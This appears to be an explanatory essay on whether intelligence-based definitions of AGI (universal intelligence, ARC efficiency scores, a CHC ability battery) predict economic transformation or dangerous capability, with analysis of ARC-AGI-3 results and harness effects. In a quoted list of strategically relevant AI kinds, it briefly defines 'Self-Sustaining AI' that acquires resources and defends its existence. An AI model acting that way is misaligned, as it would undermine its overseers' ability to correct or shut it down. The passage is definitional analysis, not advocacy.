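# Do Intelligence-Based Definitions of AGI Track Transformative or Dangerous AI?

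## What intelligence measures score and what forecasters want to know

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match or exceed people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, but there is little agreement beyond that. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, collects different kinds of definitions. Some require an economic effect, such as $100 billion in profits or world growth of 10%. OpenAI's 2018 charter requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Other definitions come from theories of intelligence, and they count a system as AGI when it scores high enough on a measure from that theory, regardless of what it then does in the world.

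Most people who forecast AI want to know when it will transform the economy or be able to do great harm. A predicted date for AGI under an intelligence-theoretic definition, which is based on an intelligence score, helps them only to the extent that AI reaches a high score at about the same time as it gains the ability to do great harm or transforms the economy.

### Three kinds of score

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) distilled experts' definitions into the idea that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expressed it mathematically. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a coin-guessing game or chess. An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward summed over all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight. Deep Blue, IBM's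 chess computer, scores very low because it excels in one complicated environment and fails in nearly all others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. They also wonder whether humans, whose brains specialise in processing input from human senses, would score very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to scoring skill alone. With enough data or built-in knowledge, a developer can bring a system to any level of skill at a given task, and the result reveals little about how the system would handle a task nobody had prepared it for. Strong chess play is evidence of a general ability to learn in a person, who must have learned the game, but not in a chess program. Chollet proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency instead, which is how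 much skill a system gains on new tasks relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles in coloured grids. The test-taker sees about three worked examples, infers the rule and draws the answer to a new case.

The ability battery is the closest of these measures to an ordinary IQ test. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper scores systems on ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from a century of test data. Each ability counts equally toward a system's AGI Score, and 100% means AGI. OpenAI's language models GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored 27% and 57%.

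These measures can give the same machine different scores. Legg and Hutter accept that if anyone could build a gigantic look-up table holding a good response to every situation, it would count as highly intelligent, because it would work well in a wide range of environments and how it does so does not affect its score. On Chollet's definition it would score poorly, since it starts with the answers and learns nothing. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares Chollet's measure and the ability battery with a scheme of AGI levels from Google DeepMind, and concludes that the three measure different quantities. Evidence linking one of these scores to economic effects therefore does not automatically count for the others.

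### The outcomes: transformative AI and dangerous capability

The term "transformative AI" took shape at a grant-maker that was deciding what to fund. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) used it for AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He wanted a more inclusive term than AGI or superintelligence, one that left room for AI that transforms society while lacking many human abilities. The term therefore allowed from the start for a system that fails an intelligence test but still has enormous effects. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) similarly argue that the older terms "human-level AI", "high-level machine intelligence" and AGI all imply that we should mainly be concerned about systems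 that are human-like or sufficiently general.

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing that by transformative AI it meant a change of "extremely large magnitude", whereas others used the word more loosely when they spoke of transformative technologies or a fourth industrial revolution. It had earlier put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, a view it called very contentious. The forecast was about an effect by a given date and did not involve a test score.

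A dangerous capability is one that would let an AI system, or a person using it, cause severe harm, such as a major cyberattack. METR describes four areas of risk: biological weapons, offensive hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and loss of human control over AI systems. It adds that systems short of AGI could also pose these risks, to a lesser degree. AI companies also set their own safety levels, which determine whether a system can be deployed. Aguilera Briones leaves these levels out of the comparison of AGI definitions because they are rules for action, not descriptions or measures of general intelligence.

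Only changes in society's output, work and institutions can confirm that AI is transformative, whereas an evaluator can in principle test a system for a dangerous capability before any harm occurs. Even a system with that capability won't necessarily cause harm. For example, METR notes that attempts to influence public opinion may be limited more by getting content in front of people than by producing it.

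### Predictive validity

Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts an outcome outside the test. Chollet writes that a test's designers would establish it by measuring how well a large sample of test-takers do at real-world tasks and statistically relating those results to their scores.

Alfred Binet's 1905 intelligence test consisted of thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and naming parts of the body, and it predicted well how children did at school. Legg and Hutter note that modern intelligence tests have significant predictive power for academic performance and other mentally demanding pursuits.

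They also explain why this record may not carry over to machines. IQ testing relies on the assumption that the person taking the test is not a bundle of special-purpose routines for answering IQ questions, but a program can be exactly that. Such a program might score respectably, they write, and be "next to useless" at anything else. The correlation in humans depends on how people arrive at their answers, so it need not hold for a machine that arrives at them differently.

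It is also hard to choose which real-life outcome to check test scores against. Legg and Hutter observe that a test of animal intelligence has no obvious measure of success; if it were number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. In AI forecasting the outcomes are clear enough, but transformative AI has never happened, so nobody can correlate scores with it. The evidence has to come from smaller effects, such as performance at paid work, and an argument that the relation would hold at a vastly larger scale.

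With a pass mark on the measure and a yes-or-no outcome, there are four cases. The examples are imaginary except for the chess computer.

| | Has the effect | Lacks the effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the measure** | A system learns any office job in a few days, and firms hand it most of their office work. | False positive: a system matches an educated adult on every test, but costs more to run than the adult's wages, so few firms use it. |
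| **Fails the measure** | False negative: a system can design a pandemic pathogen, but forgets every conversation and cannot follow a film. | Deep Blue plays superb chess and does nothing else. |

A false negative means that the effect comes before a system passes the test, so forecasters waiting for a pass get no warning. In a false positive, a system passes but little changes in the world. The same system can also fall in different cells of the table for different outcomes. The pathogen designer, for example, has a dangerous capability but might have no economic importance.

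Of the three measures, only the ability battery has a pass mark for AGI. Legg and Hutter name no value of universal intelligence at which an agent becomes AGI, and Chollet's formula is meant for comparing systems rather than certifying them as AGI. Anyone who wants to use either as a milestone has to pick a threshold, and a lower threshold produces fewer false negatives but more false positives.

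The outcome also needs a threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions in economic value without being generally intelligent. This is a fair objection to defining AGI by profit, but the iPhone is not a false negative for transformative AI, because a best-selling product changes the economy far less than an industrial revolution does.

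### What the authors of the measures claim

Legg and Hutter write that an agent with a high score would be an impressively powerful and flexible piece of technology, "with many potential uses". This is a fair claim, because a high score means, by construction, good performance in most simple and moderately complex environments. But it does not predict how such an agent would be used, and Legg and Hutter say explicitly that they offer a definition, not a practical test. They also distinguish intelligence from success in a single decision. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player has learned that answering "Yes" earns the money. Unknown to the player, answering "Yes" in that round means being shot. "Yes" is still the intelligent answer given what the player knows, although a less intelligent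 player who had missed the pattern might answer "No" and survive.

Chollet makes a stronger claim, with more caveats. He suggests that a human-level ARC solver would be practically valuable because a user could program it for a wide range of tasks with a handful of demonstrations. In support, he notes that human scores on similar tests predict success across cognitive tasks. But his own argument about chess gives reason to doubt that the same inference holds for machines. His partial answer is that ARC's evaluation tasks are new to the system and its developers, so specialised preparation should help little. Whether that is enough is an empirical question. He calls his claims "highly speculative" and likens them to Allen Newell's hope, in 1973, that progress at chess would bring progress on broad cognitive abilities. He lists "test validity is not established" among ARC's weaknesses, and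 he expected work on actual solvers to settle the point.

Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI possibly the most significant technological development in human history, but they do not tie their score to any such consequence. They are measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and the score is not "a direct predictor of automation or economic diffusion". It leaves out physical abilities and the specialised know-how that employers pay for. They warn that the total could mislead even as a summary of ability, because a system that scored 90% overall but 0% for storing long-term memories would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do.

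Towards the end of the paper they define seven kinds of AI that they consider strategically relevant. AGI is fourth on the list.

1. Pandemic AI can design and make new pathogens capable of starting a pandemic.
2. Cyberwarfare AI can plan and carry out multi-stage attacks on critical infrastructure, such as energy grids or financial systems.
3. Self-Sustaining AI can run indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence.
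4. AGI has at least the cognitive range and proficiency of a well-educated adult.
5. Recursive AI can do the whole of AI research and development by itself, and so produce markedly better AI without human input.
6. Superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest.
7. Replacement AI does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, which leaves human labour economically obsolete.

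They write that some of these "can arrive before or after AGI" but do not specify which. Superintelligence could hardly come before AGI, and Replacement AI probably couldn't either, since both seem to require nearly everything an educated adult can do. The ones that could plausibly come first are Pandemic AI, Cyberwarfare AI, Self-Sustaining AI and perhaps Recursive AI.

Pandemic AI and Cyberwarfare AI are dangerous capabilities almost by definition, and neither definition requires a high AGI Score. If either can arrive before AGI, a system that fails the battery could already help to cause a catastrophe. Recursive AI could produce rapid gains in capability by removing the need for human researchers, so the run-up to transformative effects might begin while the score was still below 100%. A system could also score 100% and leave most human labour competitive, because Replacement AI has to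 be cheap and able to do physical tasks, and the battery tests neither.

The score could still be useful to forecasters, because "not a direct predictor" leaves open that it is an indirect one. Hendrycks and colleagues cite findings that a variety of AI capabilities correlate highly with the amount of computation used in training. If so, the AGI Score may rise alongside hacking skill or performance at paid work even though neither causes the other. The list establishes that the order of arrival is open, but only data can show how far apart the arrivals would be.

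### Definition, prediction and target

People who argue about AGI often conflate three claims: that a measure defines intelligence well, that it predicts effects in the world, and that it is a good target for forecasts.

Many criticisms of intelligence measures concern only how they define intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, to justify giving simple environments more weight. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that skill-acquisition efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares general intelligence to phlogiston, an outmoded scientific concept that refers to nothing real. Even if all these critics are right,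 their objections might not matter to a forecaster, because how well a definition captures intelligence does not determine how well it tracks economic effects.

*AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a blog reply to Vallor by 4gravitons, relies on this gap. It compares AGI to the word processor, which is a coherent product even though word processing is, scientifically, a jumble of separate capabilities. The word processor radically changed office work without covering everything a secretary did in the 1960s. AGI could similarly be a machine that covers enough intellectual tasks for people to use it instead of hiring someone. On that view, the concept that matters for the economy doesn't need a theory of intelligence behind it.

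Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance but not under the psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions. It could not be judged under the economic definitions, for lack of evidence that AI was substituting for labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and asks for independent replication, but the economic result hardly depends on the scorer, because test results don't show who does the work.

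Inferring outcomes from scores therefore depends on two separate claims: that the score predicts the outcome, and that it is a good target to forecast. A score could correlate well with economic effects and still be a poor forecasting target, because the effects arrive before a system reaches the required score or because nobody can tell when it has done so. Universal intelligence in its pure form has the second problem, since no one can compute it. Small changes in the target can also shift the forecast date by decades. In expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers is 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour is 2116.

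## How universal and efficiency scores weight practical tasks

The weight an intelligence score gives each task determines how much the score reflects paid work or attacks that concern governments. Universal intelligence gives the most weight to environments with the shortest descriptions. Skill-acquisition efficiency measures skill relative to the knowledge and data used to acquire it. A task isn't valuable or dangerous just because its description is short or a system learns it quickly. If these scores track practical outcomes, it is probably because a high score requires a general ability to learn, which would also help with practical tasks.

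### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent as a sum over environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(-K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
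- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(-K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of description halves it.
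- Υ (upsilon) is the score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they think an intelligent agent prefers simple explanations. A sensible person who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in should bet on the simpler possibilities, and this weighting gives higher scores to agents that do.

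The weights therefore describe what an agent with no other information should expect, not how much each task matters to anyone. A forecaster, unlike the agent, already knows a lot about the world in which companies will use the agent.

Legg and Hutter's examples illustrate the kinds of environments that the sum weights heavily. In one, the agent can go up or down and earns a reward each time it switches. In another, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then earn sixteen times the resting reward on the way down. A program that considers only the next reward mostly stays at the bottom.

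### A trillion practical tasks

Suppose someone lists N environments that each take at least k bits to describe. Each environment has a weight of at most 2^(-k), and an agent's reward in it is between 0 and 1. Going from complete failure to perfection in all of them can therefore raise the agent's score by at most N × 2^(-k).

A trillion practical tasks of 1,000 bits each would together move the score by less than 2^(-960), or about one part in 10^289, because a trillion is slightly less than 2^40. If the up-and-down game takes 100 bits, it counts for at least 2^860 times as much as all of those tasks combined. And 1,000 bits is a low estimate, since it is only 125 characters of plain text, and a full description of an accountant's job would have to include the clients, the software and the tax code.

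One reply is that program lengths depend on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. In a language with a built-in command for "run an accounting office", accounting would have a short program and therefore a large weight. Legg and Hutter accept that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank, though they expect little effect on highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple. A complicated machine could make the score track the economy, but only because someone had already built commands for economically important tasks into the language.

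A better reply is that complex environments still carry weight as a group. An extra bit halves the weight of any one environment, but it also doubles the number of possible programs. The 2^(-960) bound on the trillion tasks' combined weight is so small only because a trillion is a negligible fraction of 2^1000. All environments above 1,000 bits together have far more weight than that, and their share shrinks very slowly as the threshold rises. An agent that failed in all of them would therefore lose much more of its score than it could by failing the trillion tasks alone.

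Most of that collective weight falls on environments unrelated to practical work, though. Legg and Hutter describe one that has a complicated structure but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Many others would be arbitrary sets of rules that no employer would want anyone to master.

There are also important tasks with short descriptions. The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is to do well there, and some very hard problems can be stated in a few lines, such as splitting large numbers into their prime factors. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on nobody being able to do this quickly, so a system that could would be dangerous, and its ability would have some weight in the score. But most jobs and most attacks involve particular people, machines and institutions, which take long descriptions.

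Someone who dislikes the weights could change them and keep the sum. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the preference for simple ones. If the weights were based on, say, the wages people earn for each task, the score would track economic performance by construction. It would then be an economic measure that no longer relied on the theory of intelligence.

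### What a near-perfect score would guarantee

The strongest reason to expect the score to be linked to performance on practical tasks is that an agent could hardly get near the top of the scale without being a very good general learner. But only an extremely high score guarantees anything by itself about a particular complex task.

The score needed to guarantee good performance on a given task can be measured against a ceiling, the score that would result if each environment were played by its own best agent. An agent's distance from this ceiling, e, is the sum of its shortfalls from the best agent in each environment, each multiplied by that environment's weight, 2^(-K(μ)). No single weighted shortfall can be larger than e, so the shortfall in environment μ is at most e × 2^(K(μ)). To guarantee performance within d of the best, the agent's score must therefore be within d × 2^(-K(μ)) of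 the ceiling. For a task of 1,000 bits and a tolerance of 0.1, this distance is about 10^(-302).

It may be impossible for any single agent to reach this ceiling. Consider two games that look identical at the start. The first gives a reward of 1 if the agent's first move is up, the second gives a reward of 1 if it is down, and neither gives any reward afterwards. Some agent can get the full reward in each game, but no agent can do so in both, because its expected rewards in the two games add up to at most 1. If each game takes 50 bits to describe, every possible agent falls at least 2^(-50) short of the ceiling. That shortfall is far larger than 10^(-302), so no achievable score would guarantee good performance at a given 1,000-bit task.

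This is a worst case, and real agents are unlikely to behave this way. An agent sees only what has happened so far, not which environment it is in. To fail at one task alone, it would have to recognise that task and then act badly, which would also reduce its reward in every other environment with the same history. A system that learned well in millions of varied environments would probably learn accounting too, but that conclusion depends on a belief about how the system learns and doesn't follow from the size of its score. Among agents well below the top, including any that people are likely to build soon, two systems could have almost the same score and perform differently on every practical task on the list.

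### Computing cost

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence. At every step, it considers all the environments that could have produced its history, weights them by simplicity, works through every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because there is no general method for calculating K. Legg and Hutter write that even if K were known, calculating the expected rewards accurately would be practically infeasible.

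*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) and *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) present MC-AIXI-CTW, a version of AIXI that can be run. It replaces the set of all possible programs with context trees, which are simple models that predict the next observation from the most recent ones. It penalises larger trees much as 2^(-K) penalises longer programs, and it samples some possible futures at random instead of working through them all. The agent learned small games such as tic-tac-toe and a cut-down Pac-Man. In theory, AIXI would master any environment that a general agent can master, and MC-AIXI-CTW falls far short of that largely because its computation is limited.

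Legg and Hutter deliberately left how much computation an agent uses out of the score. They consider resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. They consider efficiency a key goal for AI research, but not part of what intelligence means.

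Leaving computing costs out of a definition of intelligence is sensible, but a firm deciding whether to use a system has to pay them. An agent that used as much electricity as a city to answer an email could have a high score and no economic effect. It might still be dangerous if a government were willing to pay for a few answers, so leaving out cost probably distorts forecasts of economic change more than forecasts of harm.

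A practical test might not fix this. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the measure is only asymptotically computable, so a computer can approach the true value without ever settling on it, which makes a usable test hard to build. Legg and Hutter had suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments and replacing K with a complexity measure that also counts running time. That replacement would count the running time of the environment's program but not the agent's thinking time. A test that drew environments in proportion to their weights would still have less than one chance in 2^960 of drawing any of the trillion practical tasks.

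### Skill divided by priors and experience

In a simplified form, the skill-acquisition efficiency that Chollet proposed is the average, over the tasks in some chosen range, of

task value × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system has before it starts the task, including knowledge that its developers built in. Experience is the data it then learns from. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what that experience covered. A task counts only if the system reaches a chosen level of skill at it. The full formula also averages over different ways of training the system. It measures these quantities with algorithmic information theory, which is also the source of K.

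Suppose two systems each handle 95% of an insurer's claims correctly, and the task value is 1 and the generalisation difficulty is 50 for both. The first system needed 10 units of priors and experience, so it scores 1 × 50 ÷ 10 = 5. The second needed 1,000 units, so it scores 1 × 50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.05. The first score is a hundred times the second, but the insurer gets the same share of claims handled correctly from either system. The same holds for danger. If the two systems wrote equally harmful computer viruses, the victims' losses wouldn't depend on how many examples each system had studied.

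Extra experience costs money, but a software developer pays for it once and can then copy the trained system. If the first system costs $1 million to train and the second $100 million, and each serves ten million customers, the difference is about $10 per customer. People can't copy what someone else has learned, so every new accountant has to learn accounting from the beginning. Learning efficiency therefore matters much less to the economics of an AI system than to those of a school.

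It matters more when the task keeps changing or when there is little data to learn from. If the insurer rewrote its rules every month, the second system might never catch up. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run contests on his puzzles, describes the successes of today's systems in a way that fits this pattern. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that reasoning models can automate a domain if the underlying model knows enough about it and answers can be checked exactly. Companies can buy both, as they have done for programming. The foundation concludes that such models still depend on human intelligence and have limited ability in new domains, which is one of its main reasons for saying that they are not AGI.

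The same paper states that people worldwide now recognize that AI agents will transform software engineering "and eventually most of the economy". At the time, the best models scored below 1% on the foundation's new benchmark. So even the people who build the efficiency tests expect systems that learn inefficiently to be transformative, provided that developers spend enough on data and checking.

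The task value in Chollet's formula could in principle represent economic value. Suppose one system learns a puzzle worth 1 with 1 unit of priors and experience, and another learns bookkeeping worth 1,000 with 100 units. If generalisation difficulty is equal, the bookkeeping system scores ten times as high as the puzzle solver, whereas without the task values it would score a hundredth as high. Including the values moves the score in the right direction, but the bookkeeping is worth a thousand times as much as the puzzle. Because the formula still divides by priors and experience, better weights can change which tasks count but can't make the score proportional to what a system is worth.

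### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

The puzzle benchmarks that grew out of Chollet's theory don't use economic values. The newest, ARC-AGI-3, deliberately gives practical tasks no direct weight in its score. It consists of turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The designers kept out words, numbers and recognisable objects so that knowledge of the outside world shouldn't help.

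The foundation scores each level by comparing the AI's number of actions with a human baseline. Ten members of the public try each game, and the baseline is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished the level. The foundation divides the baseline by the AI's count and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the AI scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the last level has five times the weight of the first. A cap just above human efficiency stops one lucky shortcut from distorting the total.

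| Actions, relative to the human baseline | Credit if unsquared | Credit in ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 67% | 44% |
| 2 times | 50% | 25% |
| 3 times | 33% | 11% |
| 5 times | 20% | 4% |

The foundation squares the ratio of human to AI actions because an unsquared ratio would give half marks to an AI that needed twice as many actions as a person, and the foundation wanted a sharper distinction between near-human and clearly worse play. An AI that completed every level of every game with three times the human number of actions would score 11%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this scoring penalizes exploration, because every action the player takes to find out how the game works also lowers the score. To save money, the foundation stops a run once the AI has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

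How much wasted actions matter outside the games depends on the consequences of a mistake. A robot surgeon can't take back a cut, and a failed chemistry experiment uses up materials and time. The foundation has cases like these in mind when it argues that fewer actions mean less exposure to hazards. But a coding agent can test a thousand versions of a program in a sandbox and keep the one that works. Attacks differ in the same way. Someone with a stolen file of scrambled passwords can make billions of wrong guesses in private, while an intruder on a closely monitored network might be caught after two wrong moves. ARC-AGI-3 scores should be more informative about surgery and network intrusion than about coding and password guessing.

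ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game as actions. An AI can reason for any length of time between moves, and neither the reasoning nor the computing affects its score, although the foundation publishes the cost of each run alongside the score. The score also excludes anything the system learned before the test. The denominator in Chollet's formula contains all of a system's priors and experience, whereas ARC-AGI-3 measures only the experience gained during play and relies on the games being unfamiliar to make earlier learning useless.

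### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When the ARC Prize foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score by a frontier model was 0.50%, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%, because the foundation tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and context. The Standard harness carries forward whatever notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

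The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. She also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, as many did after the launch, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

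Harnesses can inflate scores without providing any evidence of general ability. The foundation found that Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that Duke University researchers had built after studying some of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The foundation's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which it does not verify, lists a purpose-built system with a claimed score of 100% on the public games.

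The Provider Adapter seems different, since its described functions are ordinary memory management, not strategies for these games. Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness is the fairer number for ranking models, because every model uses the same harness. The 99.9% it scored with the Provider Adapter may better predict what it can do at work, since a company will normally use the best memory management it can get. A forecaster who set the pass mark at 85% would have to say in advance which harness counts.

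Astra was also efficient by human standards, using fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. According to R&D World, these figures come from a run with the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning effort and cover only the levels Astra completed.

The 99.9% run cost $18,817 and the 62.7% run cost $26,098. If the test set still had the 55 games it had in April, the cheaper run cost about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human players $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most about $21 per game. By this estimate, Astra cost at least sixteen times as much per game as a person, though it took about half as many actions. In a job where actions cost little and computing is expensive, the person would still be the better choice.

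OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. But the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, wrote that a perfect score was never meant to be proof of AGI and that "we are not claiming that it is AGI" (quoted in Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, 2026). The games are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world. Live Science also notes that Astra fell in the rankings on a test of workplace tasks.

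Kamradt's position, that Astra is meaningful progress towards generalisation, is consistent with Chollet's in the spring. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* (2026), Chollet expected any rapid improvement on the benchmark to represent real progress towards AGI. But the foundation had defined beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching human action efficiency on unfamiliar games, and Astra has essentially done that with the Provider Adapter. A forecaster who had chosen to date AGI from when a system beat ARC-AGI-3 would now have a date that the benchmark's own makers reject.

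### Small solvers and new versions

Astra is at least a general-purpose model. Several much smaller systems that can't do much else have scored well on the two earlier versions of the benchmark, which used static puzzles rather than games. The Tiny Recursive Model, which *Less is More* (2025) introduced, has 7 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), while large language models have billions or more. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. NVARC, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest with 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The team trained a model with 4 billion parameters on artificially generated puzzles, then on the test puzzles' own worked examples.

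Others have since scored higher or spent less on ARC-AGI-1. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter model that the IT company Cognizant trained from scratch on ARC data. Training and testing took just over four hours on one graphics processor. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes another low-cost model. Both used the public puzzles, and both scored far lower on ARC-AGI-2, at about 17% and 7% respectively. Cognizant says that specialised models like its own can't replace large language models across every task.

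For comparison, ARC Prize reported after the 2025 contest that the best verified commercial model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different sets of hidden puzzles. Still, a specialised puzzle solver scored almost two-thirds as high as a model that people were using to write software, and nobody would expect the solver to have two-thirds of the model's economic effect.

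None of these small systems reached 85%, the mark for the contest's grand prize. They count as false positives only if the threshold is lower, such as 40% on ARC-AGI-1. They may not be a counterexample to Chollet's theory either, because it treats intelligence as always relative to a range of tasks. A model that learns coloured-grid puzzles from about a thousand examples learns efficiently, but only within that range. The small solvers do undermine the inference from a good ARC score to general usefulness, because methods that work on little besides puzzles can solve them.

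The foundation keeps revising the test in response. It believes that the large models, too, had effectively trained for the first two versions, whether or not their developers intended it. For example, the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours that ARC assigns to each number, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones and required every game to differ from the rest. It says that it will try to discount any score that comes from preparing for the benchmark. Even so, a small image-processing network won a 2025 preview contest on three hidden games with a score of 12.58%. The network learned which actions changed the screen and, according to the foundation, explored as many actions as possible to try to find a winning combination.

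The foundation also argues that the earlier versions worked as intended. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely rose while developers only made language models larger, then jumped when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering, and useful coding agents followed. This is a fair point about large general-purpose models, whose puzzle scores and usefulness rose together in 2024 and 2025. It doesn't hold for systems in general, because the small solvers' scores also rose without leading to comparable products.

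Revising a research benchmark is good policy because it keeps the test ahead of people who prepare for it. But revision makes the ARC series awkward to use as a milestone, because "AI solves ARC" means something different every few years. ARC-AGI-1 remained unsolved from 2019 to 2024. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 0.50% to at least 62.7% in less than six months.

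## How ability batteries weight practical tasks

A small program that has mastered one kind of puzzle can sometimes score well on ARC, but it can't get a high total on an ability battery. Aguilera Briones considers this an advantage of the battery. Psychologists settled the list of abilities beforehand, so a developer can't pass by picking the tests that suit its model. But the range of human abilities is different from the range of useful work, so an AGI Score can rise with little practical effect, or stay the same while a system becomes much more useful.

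### From human tests to ten abilities

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests whose scores correlate. Psychologists give many tests to many people and calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates. If people who know many words also tend to know many historical facts, and this link is stronger than their scores on other tests would predict, psychologists infer that both draw on a shared ability.

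This work produced a three-level hierarchy. The top level is the general factor, the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in people's scores. The second level contains broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and processing speed, and the third contains dozens of narrow ones, such as spatial scanning. Hendrycks and colleagues note that by the 2000s almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals followed this model, explicitly or implicitly.

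The version Hendrycks and colleagues started from has sixteen broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). They left out six that are mainly physical or sensory and built ten machine abilities from the rest. Each of the ten is worth 10% of the total and is divided into narrower abilities with their own weights.

| Ability (each worth 10%) | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
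|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typos | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reordering a list, following a long video | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
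| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not making up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognising images, rotating shapes mentally | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading speed, reaction time | 3% | 3% |
| **AGI Score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

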